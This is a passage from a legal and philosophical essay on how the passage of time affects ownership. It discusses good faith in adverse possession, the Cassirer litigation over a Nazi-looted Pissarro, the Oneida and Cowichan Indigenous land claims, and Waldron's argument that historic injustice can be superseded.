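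He found that possessors who knew they were trespassing usually lost. Judges rarely said that good faith was a requirement. They held instead that the possessor lacked a "claim of right", one of the traditional elements, or that the owner must have given permission, even when nobody had any direct evidence of it. Offering to buy the land before the period ended was nearly always fatal. (In England, the Grahams' willingness to pay had made no difference.)

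When knowing trespassers did win, they usually had something else in their favour. In a 1976 Connecticut case, the winner was a woman whose husband had deserted her. She had spent a lot of money on the property, and the owner had waited years to sue. Helmholz found only three or four cases in which a knowing trespasser won without such advantages.

Even so, he did not want courts to require proof of good faith. Often there is no evidence of what the possessor thought, and the possessor may be dead. He feared that a formal requirement would encourage speculation and perjury.

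Cunningham (1986) replied to Helmholz under the same title, *Adverse Possession and Subjective Intent*, after going back to the cases, and disagreed. Only about 105 of them directly supported Helmholz's conclusions, and almost half of those came from intermediate courts, whose decisions carry less weight as precedents. Cunningham also found that Helmholz had misreported the outcomes of two Texas cases. Helmholz had cited a 1967 case as a defeat for a man who said he was claiming the extra land inside his fence "by limitation", but the man had won. In the other case, Helmholz had listed a claimant who thought the lawn he mowed was his own as a winner, but he had lost. Helmholz conceded both errors.

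Most of the dispute was about how to read a judgment. In *Reeves v Metropolitan Trust*, a 1973 Arkansas case, the claimants won one parcel that they believed was theirs and lost another, where they kept a dog, because they admitted knowing it was not theirs. Helmholz thought their honest mistake about the first parcel explained the difference. Cunningham, in *More on Adverse Possession*, argued that they lost the second because they had never claimed it, pointing to their testimony that they did not mean to claim any land they did not own. He thought judges generally meant the reasons they gave, and that much of the litigation came from confusion about what a "claim of right" is. In a 1952 New York case, the majority seems to have held that a man had no such claim to the land under his shack because he knew it was not his, and none to the land under the edge of his garage because he thought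 it was his.

The best test is a possessor who knows that the land belongs to someone else and openly claims it anyway. On Cunningham's account this person should win, and the Texan with the fence did. But in 1982 the Supreme Court of Iowa rejected a knowing trespasser's claim because accepting it "would put a premium on dishonesty". In Nebraska, a man read up on adverse possession and then set out to use it to acquire his neighbour's land. An appeal court revived his claim in 1980, and Helmholz listed the case as one of his few exceptions. He later reported in *More on Subjective Intent* that the man had eventually lost, officially because his acts on the land did not amount to possession.

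So the textbooks overstated their position, since some American courts do hold it against a possessor that he knew the land was not his. But Helmholz's evidence cannot show how often this happens. He did not count outcomes, appealed cases are not typical of disputes, and several of his cases have another explanation. He himself described the pattern as a strong tendency rather than a rule.

### What the Ridleys would get under other rules

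The law can ignore a squatter's honesty altogether, as the House of Lords did in *Pye*. Katz (2010) defends this approach on moral grounds, arguing that the law should ratify the squatter's claim to authority over the land whatever the squatter's aims or virtue. Under the old twelve-year rule, the Ridleys would have owned the strip by July 2016, so no court would have needed to consider what they learned in 2018.

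A requirement of *good faith* can be justified on the ground that people who know they need a neighbour's land can offer to buy it, whereas people who think they already own it have no reason to. But such a rule must specify how long the good faith has to last. In 1981 a court in Washington State required it only at the start of possession. The Ridleys would pass that test, as they passed the English one, but would fail any test that required them to believe the land was theirs throughout their possession.

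Good faith rules also give people a reason not to check. If the Ridleys had ordered a survey in 2012, they might have stopped believing the strip was theirs two years too early and lost it. The Supreme Court's reading at least limits this problem. From July 2014 they could look at the plans without risking their application, whereas on the strict reading it would have been safer not to look until they had applied.

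Merrill (1985), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Adverse Possession*, called Helmholz's finding "rather startling" and proposed a compromise. A knowing trespasser would keep the land after the limitation period but have to compensate the former owner, while an honest possessor would still pay nothing. The compensation requirement is a liability rule, which lets someone take a thing for a price set by a court, whereas a property rule lets the owner refuse to sell at any price.

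The Ridleys fall between the two. They would owe Brown nothing if a court looked at their first ten years, but they would have to pay for the strip if it looked at how they were holding it when they applied. Payment seems fair for the later period, and having a court set the price would also protect the Ridleys. If Brown could refuse to sell, he could demand a sum based on what it would cost them to redesign or demolish their project, however little the strip was worth to him.

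The Strasbourg court's objection to compensating owners who miss a deadline has much less force under a scheme like the 2002 Act. Brown objected in time and still lost the strip without payment. A better objection to compensation is that valuing a few metres of garden could cost more than the strip is worth.

Fennell (2006), in *Efficient Trespass*, reverses the usual preference by arguing that only a trespasser who knows the land belongs to someone else, and documents that knowledge, should gain title. In her account, adverse possession is useful when it moves land to someone who values it much more than the owner does and cannot get it through an ordinary sale. She reasons that people who knowingly build up a life on land the owner could reclaim at any time show how much they want it, while those who occupy it by mistake don't, because they are unaware of the risk.

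The Ridleys would lose under this rule. Their thirteen and a half years of honest possession would not count, and the period could start in February 2018 at the earliest, and only if they had put in writing what they then knew. They also had no obvious need for such a rule. Brown's name was on the register and he could be contacted, so they could have tried to buy the strip. Fennell's argument is stronger where the owner has vanished or will not answer, but in England an uncontested application already deals with most of those cases.

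Staying on the land also proves little about its value to the trespasser if the owner is unlikely to notice. The law review article *Jagged Edges* reports a related criticism of adverse possession in general, that a liability rule would be far better at ensuring that a claim succeeds only when the possessor values the land more than the owner does. If the Ridleys had needed to pay Brown what the strip was worth to him, their decision to go ahead would have been better evidence that they valued it more than he did.

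## The looted Pissarro in Madrid

A stolen painting is harder to trace than land, which stays where it is and, in England, usually has its owner listed in a public register. The painting can cross several borders while its owner believes it no longer exists. In *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation*, the heirs of a Jewish woman from Berlin have spent more than twenty years in court trying to recover a Pissarro street scene that she lost to the Nazis in 1939. It now hangs in a state-owned museum in Madrid. Nobody disputes that the Nazis stole it, but under Spanish law the museum became its owner by June 1999, the year before the family found out where it was. American courts upheld that result in 2024, though two new statutes may now reverse it.

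### From Berlin to Madrid

Camille Pissarro painted *Rue Saint-Honoré, après-midi, effet de pluie* in 1897. The Cassirers, a prominent German Jewish family, bought it in 1900, and Lilly Cassirer Neubauer inherited it in 1926. Judge John Walter, who later tried the case in the federal district court in Los Angeles, described what happened next in his findings, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Supplemental Appendix* (2024).

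In 1939 Lilly and her husband needed permission to leave Germany. Jakob Scheidwimmer, an art dealer whom the authorities had appointed to value her pictures, made her sell him the Pissarro for 900 Reichsmarks, about $360, and paid the money into an account she could not use. He then made another Jewish collector, Julius Sulzbacher, trade three German paintings for it. The Gestapo confiscated it from Sulzbacher, and it sold for 95,000 Reichsmarks at a Berlin auction in 1943.

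Lilly filed a claim in 1948, and in 1954 an American restitution court confirmed that she was the owner. But nobody in the proceedings knew where the painting was, and they assumed it had not survived the war. In 1958 she settled with West Germany for 120,000 Deutschmarks, the painting's agreed value, and 14,000 of that went to Sulzbacher's heir. She kept her right to the painting itself.

The painting had in fact reached California by 1951, when a Beverly Hills gallery sold it to a local collector for $14,850. A St Louis collector bought it a year later. In 1976 Baron Hans Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza, an industrialist living in Switzerland, bought it from a New York gallery for $300,000, including commission. He agreed in 1988 to lend much of his collection to Spain, which created a foundation to run a museum for the collection in Madrid. On 21 June 1993 the foundation, called "the museum"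 below, bought 775 works from him for $350 million of public money.

Claude Cassirer, Lilly's grandson, had moved to California in 1980. He discovered in 2000 that the painting was in Madrid. He petitioned for its return in 2001 and, after Spain refused, sued in Los Angeles in May 2005. He died in 2010, and other heirs continued the case. The law professor Baylis puts the painting's value at $30 million in *Introductory Note to Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation (9th Cir.)*.

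### Three years, six years or twenty-six

Under Spanish law, the museum could have gained ownership either by buying good title from the baron, if he had it, or through its own possession.

The baron's title depended on Swiss law, because he had kept the painting in Switzerland. Swiss law gives ownership to someone who possesses a thing in good faith for long enough, but a buyer who ignores grounds for suspicion does not count as acting in good faith. Walter found that the baron had ignored several. Someone had deliberately torn labels off the back of the painting. A surviving scrap showed that the painting had once been in Berlin, but the history the dealer supplied listed only a Paris gallery in the 1890s and omitted the war years.

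The baron could also have asked John Rewald, a leading Pissarro scholar and an obvious person to consult, who had visited his collection three months before the purchase. Rewald had inherited the archive of Pissarro's son, including a card with a handwritten note that the painting was "stolen from Madame Lilly Neubauer". It is not clear whether Rewald had ever read the card, but under Swiss law a buyer who fails to make a sensible enquiry cannot rely on the argument that it might have turned up nothing.

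So the museum had to rely on its own possession. Article 1955 of the Spanish Civil Code gives ownership of a movable thing after three years of uninterrupted possession in good faith, or six years "without any other condition". Article 1941 also requires the possession to be public, peaceful and in the capacity of an owner. A museum that hangs a painting on its wall easily meets these requirements.

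Under Article 1956, thieves and their accomplices and accessories cannot gain ownership until the time limits for prosecuting the crime and for claiming compensation have also expired. For the offences the heirs alleged, these limits added five and fifteen years to the six-year period.

| Rule | Years from June 1993 | Date of ownership | Who owns the painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1955, with good faith | 3 | June 1996 | The museum |
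| Article 1955, without good faith | 6 | June 1999 | The museum |
| Article 1956, for an accessory | 26 | June 2019 | The heirs, who claimed it in 2001 and sued in 2005 |

The museum had nothing to do with the theft in 1939, so the heirs had to show that it was an accessory after the fact, or *encubridor*. In 2015 Walter took this to mean someone who tries to hide a crime, and ruled for the museum without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in 2017. Art at Law's *Cassirer v Thyssen-Bornemisza* explains that the appeal judges reasoned that Article 1956 had not changed since 1889 and must use the word as the Penal Code of 1870 did, which also covered anyone who knowingly benefited from stolen property. Walter therefore had to hold a trial on what the museum knew when it bought the painting.

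The evidence was unfavorable to Spain. In 1989 its lawyers had sixty days to check the documents, and they chose not to investigate anything the baron had acquired before 1980. In 1993 they also investigated the thirty most famous works, but the Pissarro was not among them. They foresaw that a painting or two might turn out to be stolen, so the seller pledged other paintings worth $10 million for three years, which the parties deliberately matched to the good-faith period in Article 1955.

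Walter decided in 2019 that this fell short of actual knowledge. Insuring against a small risk did not show knowledge of a large one, and no claimant had ever challenged any of the baron's paintings, which he had exhibited around the world. Walter wrote that the failure to investigate may have been irresponsible but was not criminal. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2020.

The torn labels therefore defeated the baron's claim to title but not the museum's, because Swiss law expected a buyer to take care, whereas the Spanish exception applied only to a possessor who knew of the theft. The six-year rule is also generous to possessors. Although an owner can lose track of a painting much more easily than a garden, a Spanish buyer who suspects that a painting is stolen can gain title after six years without believing it is theirs. The Ridleys in Consett needed ten years of reasonable belief to gain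 a few metres of garden.

### When does the owner's time begin?

At common law a thief cannot pass good title, and neither can anyone who buys from the thief, even honestly and at a high price. California follows this rule and has never expressly adopted adverse possession for movable things. On that basis, neither the baron nor the museum ever owned the painting.

An owner can still lose by suing too late, and American states disagree about when the limitation period begins. In New Jersey, under *O'Keeffe v. Snyder* (1980), it begins when the owner discovers who has the work, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. In New York, the period for suing an honest buyer begins only when the owner demands the work and the buyer refuses. The state's highest court applied this rule in *Guggenheim v. Lubell* (1991) even though the museum had never reported the theft of its Chagall to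 the police. A careless owner in New York may still face laches, a judge-made defence against claimants whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. But old claims can succeed there. *Court Awards Nazi-Looted Modigliani to Original Owner's Estate*, by the litigators Eilender, Kissane and colleagues (2026), reports that a New York judge ruled for the estate of Oscar Stettiner in April 2026.

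California's rule is even more favorable to owners suing a museum, gallery, auctioneer or dealer. They have six years from the day they actually discover where the work is, even if they could have found it sooner. The rule covers all stolen art and replaced a state law that had abolished the time limit for Holocaust-era claims. The Ninth Circuit struck down that earlier law in 2010 because it interfered with American foreign policy. In 2012 the district court dismissed the Cassirers' suit, holding that the six-year rule also interfered with foreign policy, but the Ninth Circuit revived the suit a year later (Art Law Report, 2015).

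In 2016 Congress passed the Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery (HEAR) Act, which gave claimants in every state six years from actual discovery to sue. Claude Cassirer had sued five years after discovering where the painting was. The museum also argued laches, a defense based on unreasonable delay, but Walter found none. Lilly had claimed the painting three years after the war and litigated for ten years, and her family had good reason to think it was gone.

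New Jersey's diligence rule would have been harder for the family to satisfy. A magazine published a picture of the painting in 1954, and the baron exhibited it in Tokyo, London, Paris and elsewhere from 1979. Still, a family that reasonably believed the painting had not survived had little reason to look through exhibition catalogues.

The time limit in Spain depended on what the possessor knew, which favored the museum because it did not know about the theft. In California it depended on what the owner knew, so the law there favored the Cassirers, who did not know that the museum had the painting.

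### Spanish law or Californian?

The case therefore depended on which law applied, and the courts spent about a decade on that question. Walter held in 2015 that Spanish law governed under both the federal test for choosing between laws and California's own. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2017, using only the federal test. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was the wrong test. A California court would apply California's test to a private museum, so it had to apply the same test to a foreign state's museum. Justice Kagan called the ruling "as simple as the conflict over [the painting's] rightful owner has been vexed" (The Algemeiner, *US Supreme Court Unanimously Sides With Jewish Family Who Owned Pissarro Painting*, 2022).

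Under California's test, a judge who finds a real conflict between two laws must apply the law of the place whose interests would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The Ninth Circuit asked California's Supreme Court how the test applied to the painting, but that court declined to answer by six votes to one. In January 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied the test itself and chose Spanish law. The museum had bought and displayed the painting in Spain and had arranged the three-year pledge around Spanish law. None of the relevant events had happened in California. The painting had spent less than a year there in the early 1950s, and Walter had earlier said California's connection rested on the "fortuitous" fact that Lilly's heir later moved there.

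This seems to apply the test correctly, which deliberately doesn't consider which law is better. If a claimant could change who owns a painting in Madrid by moving, buyers could not be sure they owned what they had bought.

But relying on the painting's location is almost as arbitrary for the family, since they had no say in where the baron sold his collection. In November 2026 a French court ordered the return of a different looted Pissarro to a Jewish banker's heirs. *French court orders restitution of Pissarro painting sold at Sotheby's for £1.2m* (Noce, 2026) reports that the court also sought to cancel a 2024 sale in London. English judges may refuse to apply a foreign rule that offends English public policy. In the *City of Gotha* case, over a painting taken from Germany, Moses J remarked that he would have been willing to refuse to apply the German law on time limits for that reason.

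### Judges who wished Spain would give it back

In 1998 Spain and forty-three other countries endorsed the Washington Principles, which call for "just and fair" solutions when the heirs of pre-war owners identify looted art. Spain reaffirmed them in the Terezin Declaration of 2009. Neither document is legally binding.

When Walter first ruled for the museum in 2015, he asked it to "pause, reflect and consider" a settlement, according to The Forward's *Judge Urges Spain Museum To Do 'Right Thing' With Nazi-Looted Pisarro*. After the trial he went further and found that the museum's refusal to return the painting was inconsistent with Spain's commitments, which he had no power to enforce. In 2024 Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her colleagues about the law but added that the outcome went against her moral compass and that Spain should have given up the painting voluntarily.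 As in *Pye*, judges upheld a title that they thought the holder should not have kept on those terms. The criticism is sharper here because Spain, unlike the Grahams, had promised to treat former owners fairly.

### Two statutes reopen the case

The litigation continued after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in 2024, although Baylis wrote at the time that the refusal brought "a conclusive end to this litigation". Later that year California passed Assembly Bill 2867, which requires courts to apply California property law when a resident sues a museum for stolen art, regardless of earlier judgments. The legislature cited the Cassirer ruling as a reason for the change.

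The heirs had meanwhile asked the US Supreme Court to take the case again. On 10 March 2025 the justices set aside the 2024 judgment and ordered the lower courts to reconsider it in light of the new statute (US Supreme Court docket, *No. 24-652*). The Ninth Circuit returned the case to Walter seven weeks later.

Congress then amended the HEAR Act. The amended act took effect in April 2026 and applies expressly to pending lawsuits. The original gave claimants longer to sue but did not stop a museum from arguing that it had become the owner in the meantime. Lufkin (2026) reports in *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art* that the amended act bars defences "based on the passage of time" and names acquisitive prescription among them. The amendment also removes the original expiry date, the end of 2026.

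The museum is challenging the new laws, and both sides have asked Walter for judgment without another trial. In July 2026 Spain's government told the court that the painting belongs to the museum and that the HEAR Act is *improcedente*, roughly "improper", according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno defiende al Thyssen* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the museum's challenge. Spain's Jewish federation has supported the heirs during the litigation, according to Libertad Digital's *El Thyssen, a punto de perder una de sus joyas* (2026).

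On 19 October 2026, Walter said he would decide based on the written arguments and cancelled the hearing scheduled for a week later. No ruling had appeared by early December.

### Can a legislature take back what time has given?

In a statement after the Supreme Court's order, the Museo Thyssen-Bornemisza (2025) stressed that the courts had confirmed its ownership and that Germany had paid Lilly in 1958.

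The payment is the weaker argument for the museum. Lilly accepted money for a painting that everyone thought was lost, and the courts have held that she kept her right to recover it. If her heirs recover the painting, Germany might fairly ask for its money back. The museum paid none of that money, so it is hard to see why it should benefit.

The objection to reopening a decided case is more serious. People who win a lawsuit should be able to stop worrying about it, and a legislature that dislikes a judgment should not be able to pick a new winner. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars Congress from making federal courts reopen final judgments, though Congress may change the law for cases still on appeal. The Cassirers' case probably counts as still on appeal, since their petition was pending when the justices set the judgment aside.

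The Norton Simon Museum in Pasadena won a dispute over a pair of Cranach panels in 2018 but now faces a new suit. Lufkin (2026), in *Two Nazi loot claims may test California statute intended to remove roadblocks*, reports that the suit was filed two days before the California statute expired. In Washington, a federal appeals court has largely withdrawn its own ruling against the descendants of a Hungarian Jewish collector because of a new law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Overturns Its Own Holocaust Art Ruling*.

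The museum's position is stronger on the separate question of whether a legislature may remove title. In *Campbell v. Holt* (1885), the Supreme Court let Texas revive a debt after the time to sue for it had expired. But the Court reasoned that a state could not revive a claim to land or goods that someone already owned through long possession, because that would take property without due process of law. It repeated the distinction in *Chase Securities v. Donaldson* (1945). If the museum became the owner in June 1999, the new statutes seem to be the kind of law the Court said would violate due process.

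The heirs can answer that under California law no possessor ever gains good title to stolen property, so the museum has no title to lose. This assumes that California law was always the right one to apply. While the six years ran, the painting and the museum were both in Spain, and no one had yet sued in California. It is more natural to say that the museum gained title under the only law then in force where the painting hung, and that American legislatures are now trying to undo that title.

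The usual defence of a limitation period is that the owner had a fair chance to sue and did not take it, and that reasoning favours the heirs. Pye had such a chance, because it knew who was on its fields. Claude Cassirer found the painting in 2000, after the Spanish period had ended, and before then he had no defendant to sue. Walter found that almost no published source connected Lilly with the painting until a new catalogue of Pissarro's work came out in 2005. The painting was on public display in Madrid throughout, but an owner with no reason to go there would not have seen it.

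The family knew the painting had been stolen but not where it was. The museum didn't know about the theft, but it could have learned of it far more easily than the family could have found the painting. Rewald was still alive when Spain's lawyers checked the collection, and one letter to him might have been enough. That would have been a small precaution for a purchase of $350 million. So the heirs have the better moral claim, and their argument is a strong reason to start counting time when the owner discovers where the property is.

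It is a weaker reason for changing the rule after the period has ended. England's 2002 land reform mostly avoided this problem by letting squatters who had already completed their twelve years keep what they had gained. But a similar reform would not help the Cassirers, or most other families whose art the Nazis took, because the periods in their cases ended long ago. Legislators who want to help them have to disturb existing titles, and should admit it.

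Spain could return the painting without raising any of these difficulties, since a state that gives up its own property takes nothing from anyone else. The 1993 contract may be an obstacle, because it forbids the museum from disposing of any work in the collection. But the seller also guaranteed in that contract that it legally owned every painting, which was not true of the Pissarro.

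## Indigenous land claims against settled owners

Unlike the Cassirers, who lost track of their painting for half a century, an Indigenous nation that loses land knows where it is, but by the time a court will hear the claim, other people may have lived there for generations. Two courts have treated this delay in nearly opposite ways. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the Oneida Indian Nation of New York had to pay city taxes on land it had bought back inside its old reservation, because the Oneida had left the area to others for too long. In 2025 a judge in British Columbia held that the Cowichan had not waited too long, and declared that they have title to part of a Vancouver suburb.

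### How the Oneidas lost their reservation

At American independence, the Oneidas' homeland covered about six million acres of what is now central New York. In 1788, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005), they ceded their land to the state but kept a reservation of about 300,000 acres. The Nonintercourse Act, which Congress passed in 1790, makes sales of tribal land invalid without federal authority. A federal treaty of 1794 guaranteed the Oneidas the use of their reservation.

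New York kept buying Oneida land anyway, and in 1795 it acquired 100,000 acres over the objections of George Washington's administration. Later administrations did not object, and federal agents encouraged the Oneidas to move west. By 1838 the Oneidas had sold all but 5,000 acres, and by 1920 they had 32 acres left. They had signed agreements and received payment, but the state had ignored a law meant to protect them from such purchases.

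Most of their lawsuits came much later.

| Dates | Defendant | What the Oneidas wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 to 1982 | United States | Fair payment for land sold under 25 treaties with New York | Dismissed at the Oneidas' own request |
| 1970 to 2002 | Oneida and Madison Counties | Two years' rent on 872 acres | $15,994 and $18,970, plus interest |
| Revived in 2000 | The same counties | Damages for about 250,000 acres, going back 200 years | Dismissed after *Sherrill* |
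| 2000 | About 20,000 private landowners | The land itself | The court refused to add the landowners to the case |
| Decided in 2005 | City of Sherrill | Exemption from property tax | The Oneidas lost |

The Oneidas sued for two years' rent as a test case. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that they could seek damages over a sale made 190 years earlier. No federal limitation period barred the suit, and the majority declined to borrow one from state law. The majority left open whether "equitable considerations", roughly the fairness of granting a remedy so late, should limit what the Oneidas could recover.

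### A petrol station in Sherrill

In 1997 and 1998 the Oneidas bought several parcels in Sherrill, a small city inside the old reservation. The tribe had transferred this land to one of its members in 1805, and he sold it to a non-Indian two years later. The Oneidas opened a petrol station, a convenience store and a textile business there, and refused to pay property tax. Sherrill tried to evict them, and they sued.

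Under an old rule of American law, the state held the underlying ownership of Indian land, while the tribe held aboriginal title, a right to occupy it. The Oneidas argued that the illegal sales had never ended their aboriginal title. Now that they had bought the underlying ownership too, they said, they held both rights, and the land was once again under their own government. Two lower courts agreed that the city could not tax it.

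The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Ginsburg's opinion distinguished whether someone has a right from what a court should do about it, and held that the Oneidas had waited too long for this remedy. It did not deny that New York had wronged them, and did not decide whether the reservation still existed in law.

Ginsburg relied partly on laches, the judge-made defence that also came up in the Cassirer case. She added acquiescence, which treats silence as acceptance when one would expect a protest. American courts mostly use it when one state has long let another govern a disputed strip of territory. She also cited a 1926 case in which the Court called it "impossible" to return land to the Yankton Sioux because many innocent buyers had since settled it. None of these doctrines has a fixed period, so it did not matter that no limitation period had expired.

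Ginsburg based the decision on how much had changed. New York and its counties had governed the area for two centuries, and over 99 per cent of its population was not Indian. The Oneidas had not asked a court for their land back until the 1970s, or claimed the tax exemption until the 1990s. Ginsburg thought the residents' "settled expectations" deserved heavy weight. She worried that a patchwork of tribal and state authority would burden local government and that the Oneidas might next claim exemption from zoning. If the Oneidas wanted tax-free land, they could ask the Secretary of the Interior to hold it in trust for them under a statute that requires the Secretary to consider the effects on local government.

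The point about zoning is partly persuasive, because a neighbour who bought a house beside a field has reason to care who decides what gets built on it. But the impossibility argument is weak here, because the Oneidas had bought the parcels on the open market and nobody had to move. Laches also fits poorly, since it normally penalises people who could have sued earlier. The lower federal courts dismissed the Oneidas' 1970 suit for raising no federal claim, and the Supreme Court reversed them only in 1974. A suit in 1870 might not have gone better. Ginsburg answered that for generations the Oneidas had complained mainly about the federal government rather than New York. That is true, but it also shows that they had not been silent.

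Justice Souter agreed with the result but thought the Oneidas' inaction bore on whether they had the right at all. A claim to govern a place depends partly on having acted as its government. This probably explains the judgment better than laches does, because the tribe's ownership of the parcels was never in doubt. It owned the petrol station as any other buyer would, but had lost the power to govern the land under it.

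### Stevens's dissent

In 1985 Justice Stevens argued that the Oneidas had brought their damages claim far too late, but in 2005 he sided with them. The Court had allowed damages for an ancient wrong despite nearly two centuries of reliance by other New Yorkers. He called it "perverse" that the majority now used the same reliance to take away an immunity that federal law had always protected.

Stevens also argued that the decision was not the Court's to make, because only Congress can shrink a reservation or let a state tax one, and it had done neither. Sherrill had not preserved the defence of laches when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and had apparently never raised acquiescence. Stevens thought the state's interest in zoning was strong enough for it to keep control, so the Court did not need to refuse the tax exemption to prevent a problem that might never arise.

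Ginsburg had written that the Court was leaving its 1985 ruling on damages undisturbed, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, later dismissed the Oneidas' much larger claim over the reservation. The State of New York's *Brief in Opposition* defended that dismissal as an application of laches, acquiescence and impossibility under *Sherrill*. The Oneida Indian Nation of New York's *Oneida Petition for Cert* objected that the appeals court had used "equitable considerations" to defeat a claim for money, contrary to both earlier decisions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011, which left in place a ruling that extended a doctrine first used to avoid disrupting a town's government to bar payment for the land as well.

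### The Cowichan village in Richmond

In 1846, when Britain asserted sovereignty over what is now British Columbia, the Cowichan lived mainly on Vancouver Island. Each summer they crossed to a village on the south arm of the Fraser River to fish. From 1871 the Crown (the government) granted land around the village to private buyers. The area is now part of the city of Richmond, with warehouses, farms, port land and some homes.

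On 7 August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, declared that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to about 732 of the 1,846 acres they claimed and have a right to fish the river for food. The trial took 513 days, probably a Canadian record, and the judgment runs to 863 pages, according to Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*.

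In Canada, Aboriginal title is a nation's collective right to land that it occupied sufficiently and exclusively when the Crown asserted sovereignty. It includes the right to control and benefit from the land. The Cowichan had to show that in 1846 they could keep others out, even when they were away for most of the year, but not that they had stayed on the land after that. This is close to the reverse of adverse possession, where a claimant who leaves before the period ends loses the claim.

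Young then treated government and private land differently. She declared Canada's and Richmond's titles in the area "defective and invalid", with some exceptions, but suspended the declaration for eighteen months so that the parties could make arrangements. OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) describes the case as the first in which a Canadian court declared Aboriginal title over land held in fee simple, or full private ownership.

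The judge did not cancel any private owner's title, because nobody had asked her to, but she held that the original grants had unjustifiably infringed the Cowichan's title, which she called a "prior and senior right". Both titles can exist over the same parcel, and BLG's *Reconciling title* (2025) explains that the Crown must negotiate with the Cowichan about how they fit together. Richmond argues that two parties cannot both have an exclusive right to the same land. The judgment doesn't fully explain how they can, and leaves much of this to negotiation or later lawsuits.

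### Why delay did not defeat the claim

The governments raised nearly every defence based on the passage of time, including British Columbia and Richmond's argument that the limitation period had expired. Young held that limitation statutes cannot stop a court from declaring whether the Crown acted constitutionally, a rule that Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *BC Supreme Court's recent Cowichan Decision* traces to earlier binding cases. Canada's constitution has protected existing Aboriginal rights since 1982, so an ordinary statute cannot remove them.

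The two governments also pleaded laches, arguing that the Cowichan had accepted the land grants or delayed without good reason. According to the law firm Cassels, they also argued that Richmond and the private owners had bought in good faith without notice of the claim. Young rejected both defences, as well as Richmond's reliance on the land register. Under the province's Land Title Act, registration is normally conclusive evidence of ownership, but Law360 Canada's *Cowichan Nation descendants successful in land claims in ‘longest trial’ in Canada* reports that in her view these provisions did not apply to Aboriginal title.

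Pye lost its fields although the register named it as the owner. Richmond may lose its land because of an older right that the register never recorded. In both cases, a buyer who checked only the register would have been misled.

Private landowners had the most to lose from the case but were not in court. The premier's office counted about 45 private properties in the title area. In 2017 an earlier judge had ruled that the Cowichan did not have to formally notify the owners, because the owners could raise any argument later if someone sued them. After the judgment, some owners had trouble getting mortgages, and the province offered financing.

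The largest owner, Montrose Properties, has about 120 hectares of industrial land there, roughly two-fifths of the title area, with distribution centres for companies such as Canadian Tire and Wayfair. It asked Young to reopen the trial, and she refused in June 2026. Blakes' *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner's Application to Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal Title* reports that she thought outsiders should not "wait and see" how a title case turns out and join only if they dislike the result. Gupta's *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title* (2026) reports the same complaint from a First Nation chief. In the end, delay counted against the landowner, although Montrose can fairly reply that the court told owners in its 2017 ruling that their turn would come later.

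Powless (2026), in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, notes that the Cowichan did not seek to invalidate private titles and do not now claim the private lots. That should reassure homeowners somewhat, though future Cowichan leaders could take a different view.

All the parties said they would appeal. The Cowichan want the other 60 per cent of their claim. The governments want the judgment overturned, and so do the Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations, whose traditional territories overlap the area. Montrose appealed the refusal to reopen the trial in July 2026. The appeals were still pending in late 2026, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court of Canada. That court may address relevant issues sooner, because in October it agreed to hear another First Nation's title claim, to part of Nootka Island off Vancouver Island (Winnipeg Free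 Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation's Nootka Island claim* (2026)).

### Waldron's water holes

Both courts had to interpret particular constitutions and statutes. Philosophers have asked more generally whether the duty to return unjustly taken land can end. Jeremy Waldron's *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) gives the best-known argument that it can.

Waldron starts from the idea that what counts as a fair holding depends on circumstances. Suppose several groups live on a savanna, each with its own water hole, and there is plenty of water for everyone. Group P may then keep its hole to itself. If every other hole dries up, P must share, although it acquired its hole fairly and has done nothing wrong. A rightful owner can therefore lose the right to exclude others when circumstances change.

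In another version of the story, group Q pushes its way in while water is still plentiful and insists on using P's hole as well as its own. This is plainly unjust. Then the drought comes, and only P's hole is left. Q is already drinking there because of its earlier wrong, but P would now have to let Q in anyway. Q's presence has become just, and Waldron says the injustice has been *superseded*. The original intrusion was still wrong, but justice no longer requires Q to leave.

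He thinks something similar may have happened where European settlers took land. A few thousand people might fairly have kept a vast territory when land was abundant, but perhaps not once millions needed somewhere to live. He says this depends on the facts, and that some Indigenous land may still be held unjustly.

The argument supports the settlers less than it may seem to, because Q gains a right to share the waterhole but no right to exclude P. Supersession replaces the question of who held the land first with that of how it would be fair to divide the land now, and a fair division may be very different from the present one.

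In *Sherrill*, the growth of towns is a good reason not to evict 20,000 landowners, but a much weaker reason to make the Oneidas pay tax on land they bought from willing sellers. When the case was decided, they owned about 17,000 acres, less than 1.5 per cent of the two counties, and any division based on present needs might well leave them with more. Ginsburg's opinion resembles Waldron's argument when it describes how wilderness became cities, but she was weighing what residents had come to expect, while Waldron asks what people are owed, which may be less than they expect to keep.

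Richmond is closer to Waldron's savanna after the drought, because land near Vancouver is scarce and families live on some of it. If supersession protects anyone in these two cases, it protects those families. It protects a warehouse owner less, and a city or federal government with land to spare less still. Waldron could therefore partly accept the result of Young's different treatment of private and public land, although she reached it because of what the Cowichan had asked for. A proper test would also need to consider what land the Cowichan have elsewhere.

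### What would the heirs have done?

George Sher approached the problem through compensation in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981). Compensation means giving people roughly what they would have had if nobody had wronged them. Sher pointed out that this becomes harder to justify the more they would have had to do to acquire that wealth.

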